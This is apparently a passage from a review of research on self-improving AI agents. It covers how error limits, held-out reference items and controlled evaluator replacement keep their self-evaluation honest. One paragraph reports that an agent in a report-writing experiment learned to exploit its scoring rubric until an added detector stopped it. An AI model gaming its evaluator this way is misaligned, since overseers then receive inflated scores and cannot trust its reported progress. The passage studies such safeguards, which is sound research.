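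With an error limit for the whole run, later attempts rarely pass. In one calculation, a real improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level but only a 4.6% chance at the level for the tenth attempt. In four sets of simulations, 0.15–0.20% of runs with this limit accepted a useless or harmful change, compared with 3.35–3.95% when every attempt had its own 5% limit. But nearly all of the prevented errors involved changes that made no difference, and the agents ended with lower scores after more testing. This evidence supports a limit for the whole run only if a single bad change could do serious damage.

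### When the evaluator changes

Wu and colleagues also require the evaluator to stay outside the agent's control and any change to it to have a new justification. Even an honest change can make results misleading. If the shop replaced the lenient critic with the strict one, the pass rate would fall from 93.9% to 63.3% with no change in the quality of the work.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) explains that most guarantees for learning systems assume the system produced neither its data nor its evaluator. When an agent produces both, the guarantees no longer apply, although their conclusions may still be true. Sengupta's system combines e-values with a fixed error budget, but whether the guarantees hold in that setting is still an open question.

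Some tasks have no reliable evaluator. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of drawback. The system searches for a combination that agrees with ten reference items, then checks it against reference items not used in the search. On programming, database queries and report writing, agents trained with this metric improved 88–110% as much as they did when trained with the true answers or the best available rubric.

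Without the safeguards around the reference items, the metric no longer detected anything useful. In report writing, the agent learned to exploit the rubric, which a separate judge detected. The researchers fixed this by adding one detector, after which another judge picked the new reports over the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. That judge is also a model, so its verdicts are open to the same doubts as any other model's.

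Ten items are a weak test on their own. A metric that is right on only 74% of items will match all ten about 5% of the time. A search through many metrics has many chances to find a lucky match, so the unseen reference items are essential.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which also improves its evaluators but changes them only at set checkpoints. To replace the old evaluator, a new one must do better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, as judged by a cautious estimate that allows for luck. The system then erases every score the old evaluator gave. In a test that kept the old scores, the new evaluator hardly affected which agents ranked highest.

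Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed examples also limit what the evaluator can learn to measure. If the shop's examples contained only single refund claims, a new critic could get all of them right without trying two claims on one order.
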